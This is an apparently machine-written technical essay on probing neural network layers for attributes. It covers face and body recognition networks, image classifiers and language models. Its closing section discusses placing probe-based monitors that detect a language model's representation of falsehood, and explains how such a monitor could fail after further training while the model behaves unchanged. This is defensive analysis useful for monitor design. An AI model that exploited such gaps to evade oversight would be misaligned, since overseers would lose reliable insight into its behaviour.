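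The small number of videos offers another explanation. If pitch and yaw hardly change during a video, a critic can predict them by recognizing the video, just as it could predict body mass index by recognizing the person. Identifying one of 31 equally long videos gives $\ln 31 \approx 3.4$ nats of information, more than enough to account for the reported values. Every attribute would then become easier to read as the network separated people and scenes, which would also explain why the curves rise together. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not report how much pose varies within each video, but holding out entire videos would test it.

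#### A ceiling for identity

Pal and colleagues also measured the expressivity of identity, for comparison, and report that it typically lay between 4 and 6 across layers. They give no unit, but their formula uses natural exponentials, which implies nats. The entropy of identity is greatest when all 251 people are equally common, and it is then

$$\ln 251 \approx 5.53 \text{ nats}$$

No representation can have more mutual information with identity than that. The ceiling is lower if some people appear more often than others, or if some do not appear in a given band. The upper end of the reported range therefore cannot be mutual information in nats. In bits, the ceiling would be about 8, and the whole range would fit under it.

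The Donsker-Varadhan bound cannot exceed the ceiling, but estimates of it from small batches can. Pal and colleagues trained their critics on batches of 100. If the 251 people are equally common, a batch of 100 mismatched pairs has a 67% chance of containing no pair in which the image and the identity label match by accident. A critic that scores 10 for a match and 0 otherwise has a bound of 5.51 nats over the whole population, just below the ceiling. In a batch with no accidental match, its estimate is 10 nats, and the average over many batches is about 8.2.

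The paper does not state whether the reported figures are averages over batches, so this is only one possible cause. The printed formula also leaves the attribute out of the term for mismatched pairs. This is probably a notation error, but if the code also omitted it, the result would not be a lower bound on mutual information.

If the features were full layer states, their true mutual information with identity cannot rise with depth. A rising estimate must then be too low at the earlier layers, too high at the later ones, or both. Pal and colleagues treat the rise as a sanity check on the estimator, but in this case it is a sign of error. If the features were only part of each layer, the true value can rise, but a rising estimate is not evidence of whether the estimator is accurate.

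They also find that identity always has higher expressivity than the other attributes. If each person has one body mass index, it is a function of identity, so the theorem guarantees that no layer's true mutual information with body mass index is higher than with identity. For body mass index, the finding is therefore not evidence of anything specific the network has learned.

#### Ceilings and rankings

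Ceilings also affect how attributes rank. On IJB-MDF, Pal and colleagues place gender far below body mass index and conclude that it contributes little to identity representations. But gender is limited to 0.69 nat and body mass index is at 2 or more, so gender would rank far lower even if a critic could recover it perfectly.

In PFD's final layer on BRIAR, gender scored 0.428, about 62% of its maximum. Body mass index scored 1.232, but if each of the 2,077 people had a different value and all were equally common, its maximum would be about 7.6 nats and its score would be only 16% of that. Body mass index therefore ranks higher by raw score, and gender ranks higher by share of the maximum. Neither ranking is correct in general, because the first measures the average reduction in uncertainty and the second measures the share of the possible reduction. Both papers warn that attribute entropy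 affects comparisons between attributes, but they still draw conclusions from the rankings.

The ceilings do not affect comparisons of the same attribute at different depths, since the images and labels are the same at every depth. They therefore cannot explain why the encoding of body mass index rises with depth or why that of yaw falls.

### Linear probes on body networks

Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, trained four body recognition networks, two vision transformers and two based on ResNet, on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. They then used ordinary probes instead of critics to read attributes from the 2,048 numbers in each network's final output. The probes used logistic regression, a linear classifier.

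To test gender, they trained the probe on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so it could not succeed by remembering individuals. The studies of expressivity lack this control. They found gender information in all four networks, and could also decode whether a person was walking towards the camera or across its view, and which of three datasets an image came from. *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes a face recognition network that retained gender and viewpoint while generalizing over changes in the image.

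The test of viewpoint was less strict. Metz and colleagues split the images at random between training and testing, and the images came from sequences of the same 94 people, so some test images probably closely resembled training images. But each person appeared in both views, so recognizing the person would not have been enough to identify the view.

Pal and colleagues object that logistic regression detects only linearly readable information and depends on how well a classifier performs. They are right about linearity, so a failed linear probe is little evidence that the information is missing. But a successful probe is stronger evidence than they allow, because its accuracy on new people gives a lower bound on mutual information through Fano's inequality. A critic's estimate of mutual information has no such guarantee if the researchers train and score the critic on the same images.

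The two groups also disagree about whether better networks retain less attribute information. Pal and colleagues found the lowest expressivity in SemReID, the best of their three networks at identifying people, and inferred that it suppresses attributes more effectively. Metz and colleagues found that their stronger networks seemed to retain more information about gender and viewpoint. Three networks in one study and four in the other are too few to establish a trend. The studies also used different measures, and a linear probe may detect an attribute that a poorly trained critic misses. Running the same linear probe on SemReID's final features would show whether its near-zero readings for yaw are due to the network or the critic.

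Metz and colleagues examined only the final output, so their results cannot confirm or refute the rise of body mass index or the peak in yaw, but they do bear on what high expressivity means. Pal and colleagues (2025) call body mass index the most critical attribute for recognizing identity because its expressivity is highest. Metz and colleagues removed the directions in which the final vectors varied most and found that identification usually improved. For some networks on one dataset, the rate at which the best match was the right person rose by almost 90%. Some of the most prominent content of these vectors was therefore hindering identification. Metz and colleagues did not check which attributes those directions carried, and nobody has yet removed body mass index from a body recognition network to test whether identification gets worse.

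## Image classifiers and language models: where attributes are easiest to read

Image classifiers are simpler to study than face and body networks, because researchers can probe them for the same classes that engineers trained them to recognize. Alain and Bengio did this with ResNet-50 and the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They trained a linear probe after each of its 16 residual blocks and measured its error on new photographs:

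| Blocks | Channels | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4 to 7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point. The probes came after each block's addition but received only each channel's average over the image, not the full state.

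The larger number of probe inputs at later blocks explains little of the improvement. The number of averages given to the probe doubles from one group of blocks to the next, but the first two doublings barely changed the error. The error fell by 26 points between blocks 8 and 13, where every probe had 1,024 inputs.

By Fano's inequality, 31% error on 1,000 equally common categories means that every full layer state contains at least 6 of the possible 10 bits of information about the category. This includes the state after the first block, even though the probe there was wrong 94% of the time. The averages may have gained information with depth, as in i-RevNet.

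For another classifier, Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations from its layer. Error again fell almost steadily with depth. But layers ranged from about 4,000 to 426,320 activations, so each probe received between 0.2% and 25% of its layer. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this favours the small layers, though 11 of the 17 probes were on layers with more than 200,000 activations.

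They also built a deliberately bad 128-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits, with a connection that carried the input around the first half. Their probes found no useful signal passing through the bypassed half, but the later layers learned the task from the input carried by the bypass. Plotting the information in each layer separately would therefore show a real rise where the bypass rejoins the network.

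### Why a linear last layer favours a rise

An image classifier ends in a linear classifier, so training pushes the representation just before that step to make the classes separable by a flat boundary. Alain and Bengio point out that this pressure acts directly only on the end of the network, so any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

Training does not require the improvement to be gradual. In the 20-bit example, suppose each step of a network replaces two of the remaining bits with a single bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After 19 steps, one bit is left, and it is 1 if the original number of ones was odd. Until then, the answer depends on whether an odd number of the remaining bits are ones, which no linear probe can predict better than a constant guess. Linear V-information therefore stays at zero through step 18 and rises to 1 bit at step 19. This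 network would perform its task perfectly, so the steady rise in real classifiers is an empirical finding that needs its own explanation, which Alain and Bengio left to future work.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) state in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* that, in a network with one hidden layer and the best possible output weights, training accuracy improves exactly when the hidden layer becomes more linearly separable. This is true by definition if separability means the accuracy of the best linear classifier. Their main measure is slightly different: the share of pairs, one example from each class, that the best linear score puts in the right order. This share can exceed the best linear accuracy, although they state that it never does. For example, if the scores of two equally common classes are normally distributed and their averages are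 one standard deviation apart, 76% of pairs are in the right order while the best accuracy is 69%.

### The geometry of a single step

A more recent account works out which steps can change separability. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, take the samples $T$ of one target class and the samples $C$ of all other classes. They look for a flat boundary that keeps the whole target class on one side and lets in as few other samples as possible:

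$$s(T,C) = 1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\min_{H \supseteq T}|C \cap H|$$

$H$ is everything on one side of the boundary, and vertical bars denote the number of samples. The measure is 1 if a flat boundary separates the target class completely, and it can be negative if samples from other classes in $H$ outnumber the target class.

For the two-bit toy network, let the target class be the two inputs whose bits match, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any linear boundary with both on one side also has at least one of (0, 1) and (1, 0) on that side, so the measure is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. After the two ReLU units, a linear boundary can separate the target class from both other inputs, and the measure is 1.

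Wei and colleagues prove that multiplying by a matrix and adding constants leaves the measure unchanged if different vectors stay different. Any change must then come from the activation function. They give conditions under which functions such as ReLU and GELU are guaranteed to keep excluding every sample that the boundary already excluded and to exclude some more. The improvement was at least the guaranteed amount in all 8,202 controlled tests where the condition for keeping the earlier exclusions held.

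A matrix step can still prepare the data for an improvement. One of their constructions computes a quantity $g$ along with its negative. The two add up to zero, so the pair adds nothing for a linear classifier beyond $g$ itself. After a ReLU, they add up to the absolute value of $g$:

$$\text{relu}(g) + \text{relu}(-g) = |g|$$

With $g = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, this sum is 1 when the two bits match and 0 when they differ. The matrix step transformed the data so that the ReLU could make the classes easier to separate, but it did not make them easier to separate on its own.

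The results for Alain and Bengio's digit network fit this account. Before training, probe error dropped most at the first ReLU. After training, it kept falling with depth, apart from a small interruption at a matrix step.

Wei and colleagues then examined a small vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Each of its 12 blocks includes a feed-forward module, which multiplies by a matrix, applies GELU and multiplies by another matrix. In the first module of the trained network, their search found a perfect boundary for 7 classes before GELU and 177 after it. In the second module the counts were 173 and 177, and from the third module onwards both were 177. Even with random weights, GELU raised the count in the first module from 0 to about 65.

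These counts are minimums because the search may miss a boundary that exists. They also cover only the training images. A boundary that separates a class perfectly in training may fail on new images, so early saturation doesn't conflict with the steady fall in error on new photographs in ResNet-50. The measurements are taken inside residual blocks, so they capture only part of the network's state, but each comparison across a GELU is exact because the GELU's output depends only on the activations just before it.

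The theory does not cover attention or the addition at the end of a residual block. It does not imply that separability must rise either, because an activation function can also readmit samples that an earlier step had excluded.

### Position, size and pose

Attributes can become easier to read with depth even when a network is not trained to report them. In 2016, neuroscientists reported that an object's position, size and pose were easier to decode from a macaque monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition, than from an earlier stage. These attributes also became easier to decode in the later layers of a network trained to categorize objects.

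The data processing inequality barely constrains the monkey results, because recordings cover only a sample of neurons in each area. For example, the conference abstract *Representation of Object Depth with the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* describes recordings from 576 sites in two animals. Its results for artificial networks suggest that the encoding changes form with depth, since an object's size and its distance from the viewer were entangled in early layers and easier to tell apart in later ones.

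It is less clear why a network would make an attribute easier to read when it wasn't trained to estimate that attribute. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, tested whether the variety of the training images could be one cause. They used a 3D graphics engine to generate up to 100 million pictures of single objects from 117 categories, at random positions and angles against random backgrounds. They trained networks to estimate one attribute and used linear probes to decode another at several depths. They compared these networks with others trained on images in which the second attribute varied less.

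Xie and colleagues found that networks' middle layers encoded an attribute better when it varied more in the training images, even when the attribute didn't help with the task. Networks trained only to estimate distance, position or rotation encoded an object's category better if the training images included many categories. Networks trained to categorize objects also encoded position better if objects had appeared in varied positions.

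Training with varied positions made position easier for a linear probe to decode in the middle layers of the category networks, but harder in the last two. The first of these last two layers averages each channel over the picture, which removes much of the spatial arrangement. Both sets of networks contain this step, so the difference between them must come from training.

Xie and colleagues also found that networks trained on different targets arranged images similarly in their early and middle layers but differently in the last few. This supports the idea that the target shapes the last layers most, though the researchers say the size and mechanism of the effect of variety need more study.

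The choice of probe family also affects how well position can be read. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) read position from networks trained to classify objects, using a probe with a single convolutional layer that covered 3 by 3 neighbourhoods. Adding layers to the probe improved the reading for every network tested. Two such layers cover a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, so the larger probe did more computation and also drew on a wider area of the image. The small probe's low scores were therefore partly due to the smaller area it covered.

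### Middle layers of language models

In language models, the best layer to read is often an earlier one than the last. Researchers have studied which layers capture syntax and semantics since at least 2019 (Tenney and others). *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison using 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which tests how useful a model's vectors are for classifying, clustering and reranking texts. None of these tasks was the models' training target.

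They tested every layer of several kinds of model:

- Pythia and Llama 3, which are decoder-only transformers
- BERT, which can use the words on both sides of each position
- Mamba, which processes text without attention
- LLM2Vec models, which adapt language models to produce vectors for whole texts

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had found that the best intermediate layer beat the final one by at least 2% in Pythia 410M, Mamba 130M and an LLM2Vec model.

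Picking the best of many layers exaggerates small advantages. If 24 layers were equally good and each average score had an independent random error of half a point, the highest score would beat the last layer's by about one point on average. Errors are probably similar across layers tested on the same texts, which reduces this effect. The effect is much too small to explain an advantage of 16 points, but an advantage of 2 points should be checked on texts that weren't used to choose the layer.

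The benchmark needs one vector per text, but a transformer layer produces one vector per token, so each score describes a summary of those token vectors. Clustering and reranking scores also depend on how close the vectors are. An invertible step that stretches one direction can change which texts are close, and therefore the score, without changing mutual information or linear V-information.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes similar patterns across layers for other measures. In multilingual models, the similarity between representations of different languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the network and then declined. In four encoder-decoder models, improvements in how well representations matched brain activity never peaked in the final layer.

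#### Compression without loss

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of middle layers as a balance between keeping information and discarding noise. Their evidence includes a quantity called matrix-based entropy. They compute the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between vectors, which show how much the vectors spread in each direction, and divide each by the total to get shares $p_i$. In the simplest version, the entropy is

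$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the tokens within a prompt, this entropy dips sharply in the middle of Pythia, a pattern that Skean and colleagues interpret as compression.

A dip in entropy shows that a few directions dominate the layer, which could affect how easily a probe or a distance comparison works. It does not show that the layer has lost information. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two shares are equal, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies the first activation by 10, the shares become 100/101 and 1/101, and the entropy falls to 0.08 bit. This step is invertible, so it loses no information. For decoder-only models with smooth activation functions, the injectivity theorem implies that the full layer states almost certainly keep the whole prompt.

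#### Does predicting the next item cause the peak?

Skean and colleagues also probed five vision transformers for ImageNet categories. Accuracy rose through to the final layers in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, but peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image as a language model predicts the next token. They conclude that this autoregressive training causes the strong compression in the middle layers and the accompanying peak in accuracy, whether the data are words or images.

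AIM supports this, but it is a single model and differs from the other four in more than its training objective. BERT is a problem for the explanation because it learns to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, yet its intermediate layers still beat its final layer. BEiT similarly learns to fill in hidden image patches, but its accuracy rose through the final layer. The training objective alone therefore doesn't determine whether the final layer is the best, and the relation between the objective and the attribute also matters. ViT learned the ImageNet categories themselves, so training directly favored making them readable in its final layers.

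### Moving information and changing its form

Two changes happen in a transformer block, and both can raise a probe's score at one token position. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward module then computes something new from what is there. In simplified form, if $r_i$ is the vector at position $i$,

$$r_i' = r_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} V r_j, \qquad r_i'' = r_i' + F(r_i')$$

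The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ control how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, $V$ is a learned matrix, and $F$ is the feed-forward module.

In the earlier two-word sentences, the noun's number is $x_1$, the verb's number is $x_2$, and the attribute is whether they disagree. Suppose attention copies $x_1$ to the verb's position, and the feed-forward module then adds the unit $\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ there. Disagreement equals $x_1 + x_2$ minus twice this unit, so a linear probe at that position can now read it.

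| Stage | Mutual information at the verb's position | Linear V-information at the verb's position | Mutual information in both positions | Linear V-information in both positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After attention | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After the feed-forward module | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A linear probe at the verb's position detects only the second change. A nonlinear probe there would detect the first, and a nonlinear probe on both positions would score 1 bit throughout. Running all three can therefore help distinguish movement of information from a change in its form, although a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

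The two changes can also make attributes harder to read near the final layers. In a decoder-only model, later positions can use an earlier position's middle layers through attention, so training can favor keeping attributes there that will matter many words later. After the last attention step, a position's vector is no longer available to other positions. It is used only to predict the next token, through a final matrix that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

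Attributes that affect the next token should stay readable in a language model's final layer. If the next word is a verb, knowing whether the subject is singular or plural helps to choose between "bark" and "barks". Whether an earlier sentence was true may make no difference to the next word, in which case training doesn't favor keeping that attribute easy to read in the final layer.

The truth of a statement may become harder to read in later layers even if the model never erases it. Suppose a middle layer stores truth as +1 or −1 along some direction, and unrelated content adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 along the same direction. Reading that direction alone gives 84% accuracy. If the final layers add content for the next token that raises the standard deviation to 5, accuracy falls to 58%. A linear probe could regain accuracy by estimating the added content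 from other activations and subtracting it, but it would need enough examples to learn how.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

A probe's raw accuracy can be high for reasons that have little to do with the attribute. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by memorizing each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) measure how well a probe can memorize in this way. The researcher gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

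Suppose a probe predicts part of speech with 95% accuracy at layer 1 and 96% at layer 6, while its accuracy on the control task falls from 90% to 70%. The raw curve is almost flat, but selectivity rises from 5 to 26 points. The score at layer 6 is therefore harder to explain by the probe memorizing words. But most of the rise comes from words becoming harder to recognize, not from part of speech becoming easier to read, so a selectivity curve should be shown with both accuracies.

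The test proposed earlier for body recognition networks, swapping body mass indexes between people, is a control task of the same kind. For a probe that detects truth, a researcher might assign random labels to topics and measure how well the probe could do by recognizing a statement's topic.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and others proposed in 2021, asks what a layer adds to a baseline $B$, such as the model's initial vector for the same word. For a probe family $\mathcal{V}$, it measures

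$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(L \to A \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid B, L)$$

The researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the layer together, then takes the difference in loss. This can change which layer ranks highest. Suppose the baseline alone gives 0.80 bit about an attribute. Layer 3 gives 0.85 bit alone and 0.86 with the baseline, while layer 8 gives 0.70 alone and 0.98 with the baseline. Ordinary probing ranks layer 3 higher, but layer 8 adds three times as much information beyond the word itself, 0.18 bit compared with 0.06.

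The choice of baseline also determines what a positive result means. If the baseline is the network's complete input, every layer is a function of it, so the true conditional mutual information is zero at every depth. Any positive conditional V-information then measures computation that the network has done and no probe in the family could do. If the baseline is only one word's vector, the result can also include information that attention brought from other words.

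### Choosing a layer for a monitor

A developer who wants to detect when a language model produces a statement that it represents as false can train a probe at every layer and keep the one that performs best on held-out examples. This is reasonable for detection if the developer then measures the chosen probe on a third set of examples, but it does not show where the model uses the attribute.

Suppose layer 10 computes whether a statement is false, layer 12 uses the result to choose the next words, and layer 16 contains a larger copy of the result, which nothing later uses. A probe may be most accurate at layer 16 because the larger copy is easiest to read, but changing that copy would not affect the model's words. If further training altered the copy but not the computation at layer 10, a monitor that relies on the layer 16 probe could fail while the model behaved as before.

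During training, Inception v3 has an auxiliary branch with its own classifier, which helps the main network learn and which engineers can discard afterwards. Alain and Bengio found that partway through training, the error on this branch was slightly lower than at the main output. The branch was then a better place than the main output to read an image's category, although removing it would not have changed any of the main classifier's answers.

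To find where a model uses an attribute, a researcher has to change the attribute at one layer and observe the output, as in the erasure experiments on BERT. The layer where this has the largest effect may come before the layer where the attribute is easiest to read, because a change has to precede the computation that depends on it. A monitor on the earlier layer may be less accurate on ordinary examples but more closely tied to the behaviour it is meant to detect. Testing monitors on both layers after the model has changed, for instance through fine-tuning, would show whether the closer tie is worth the lost accuracy.
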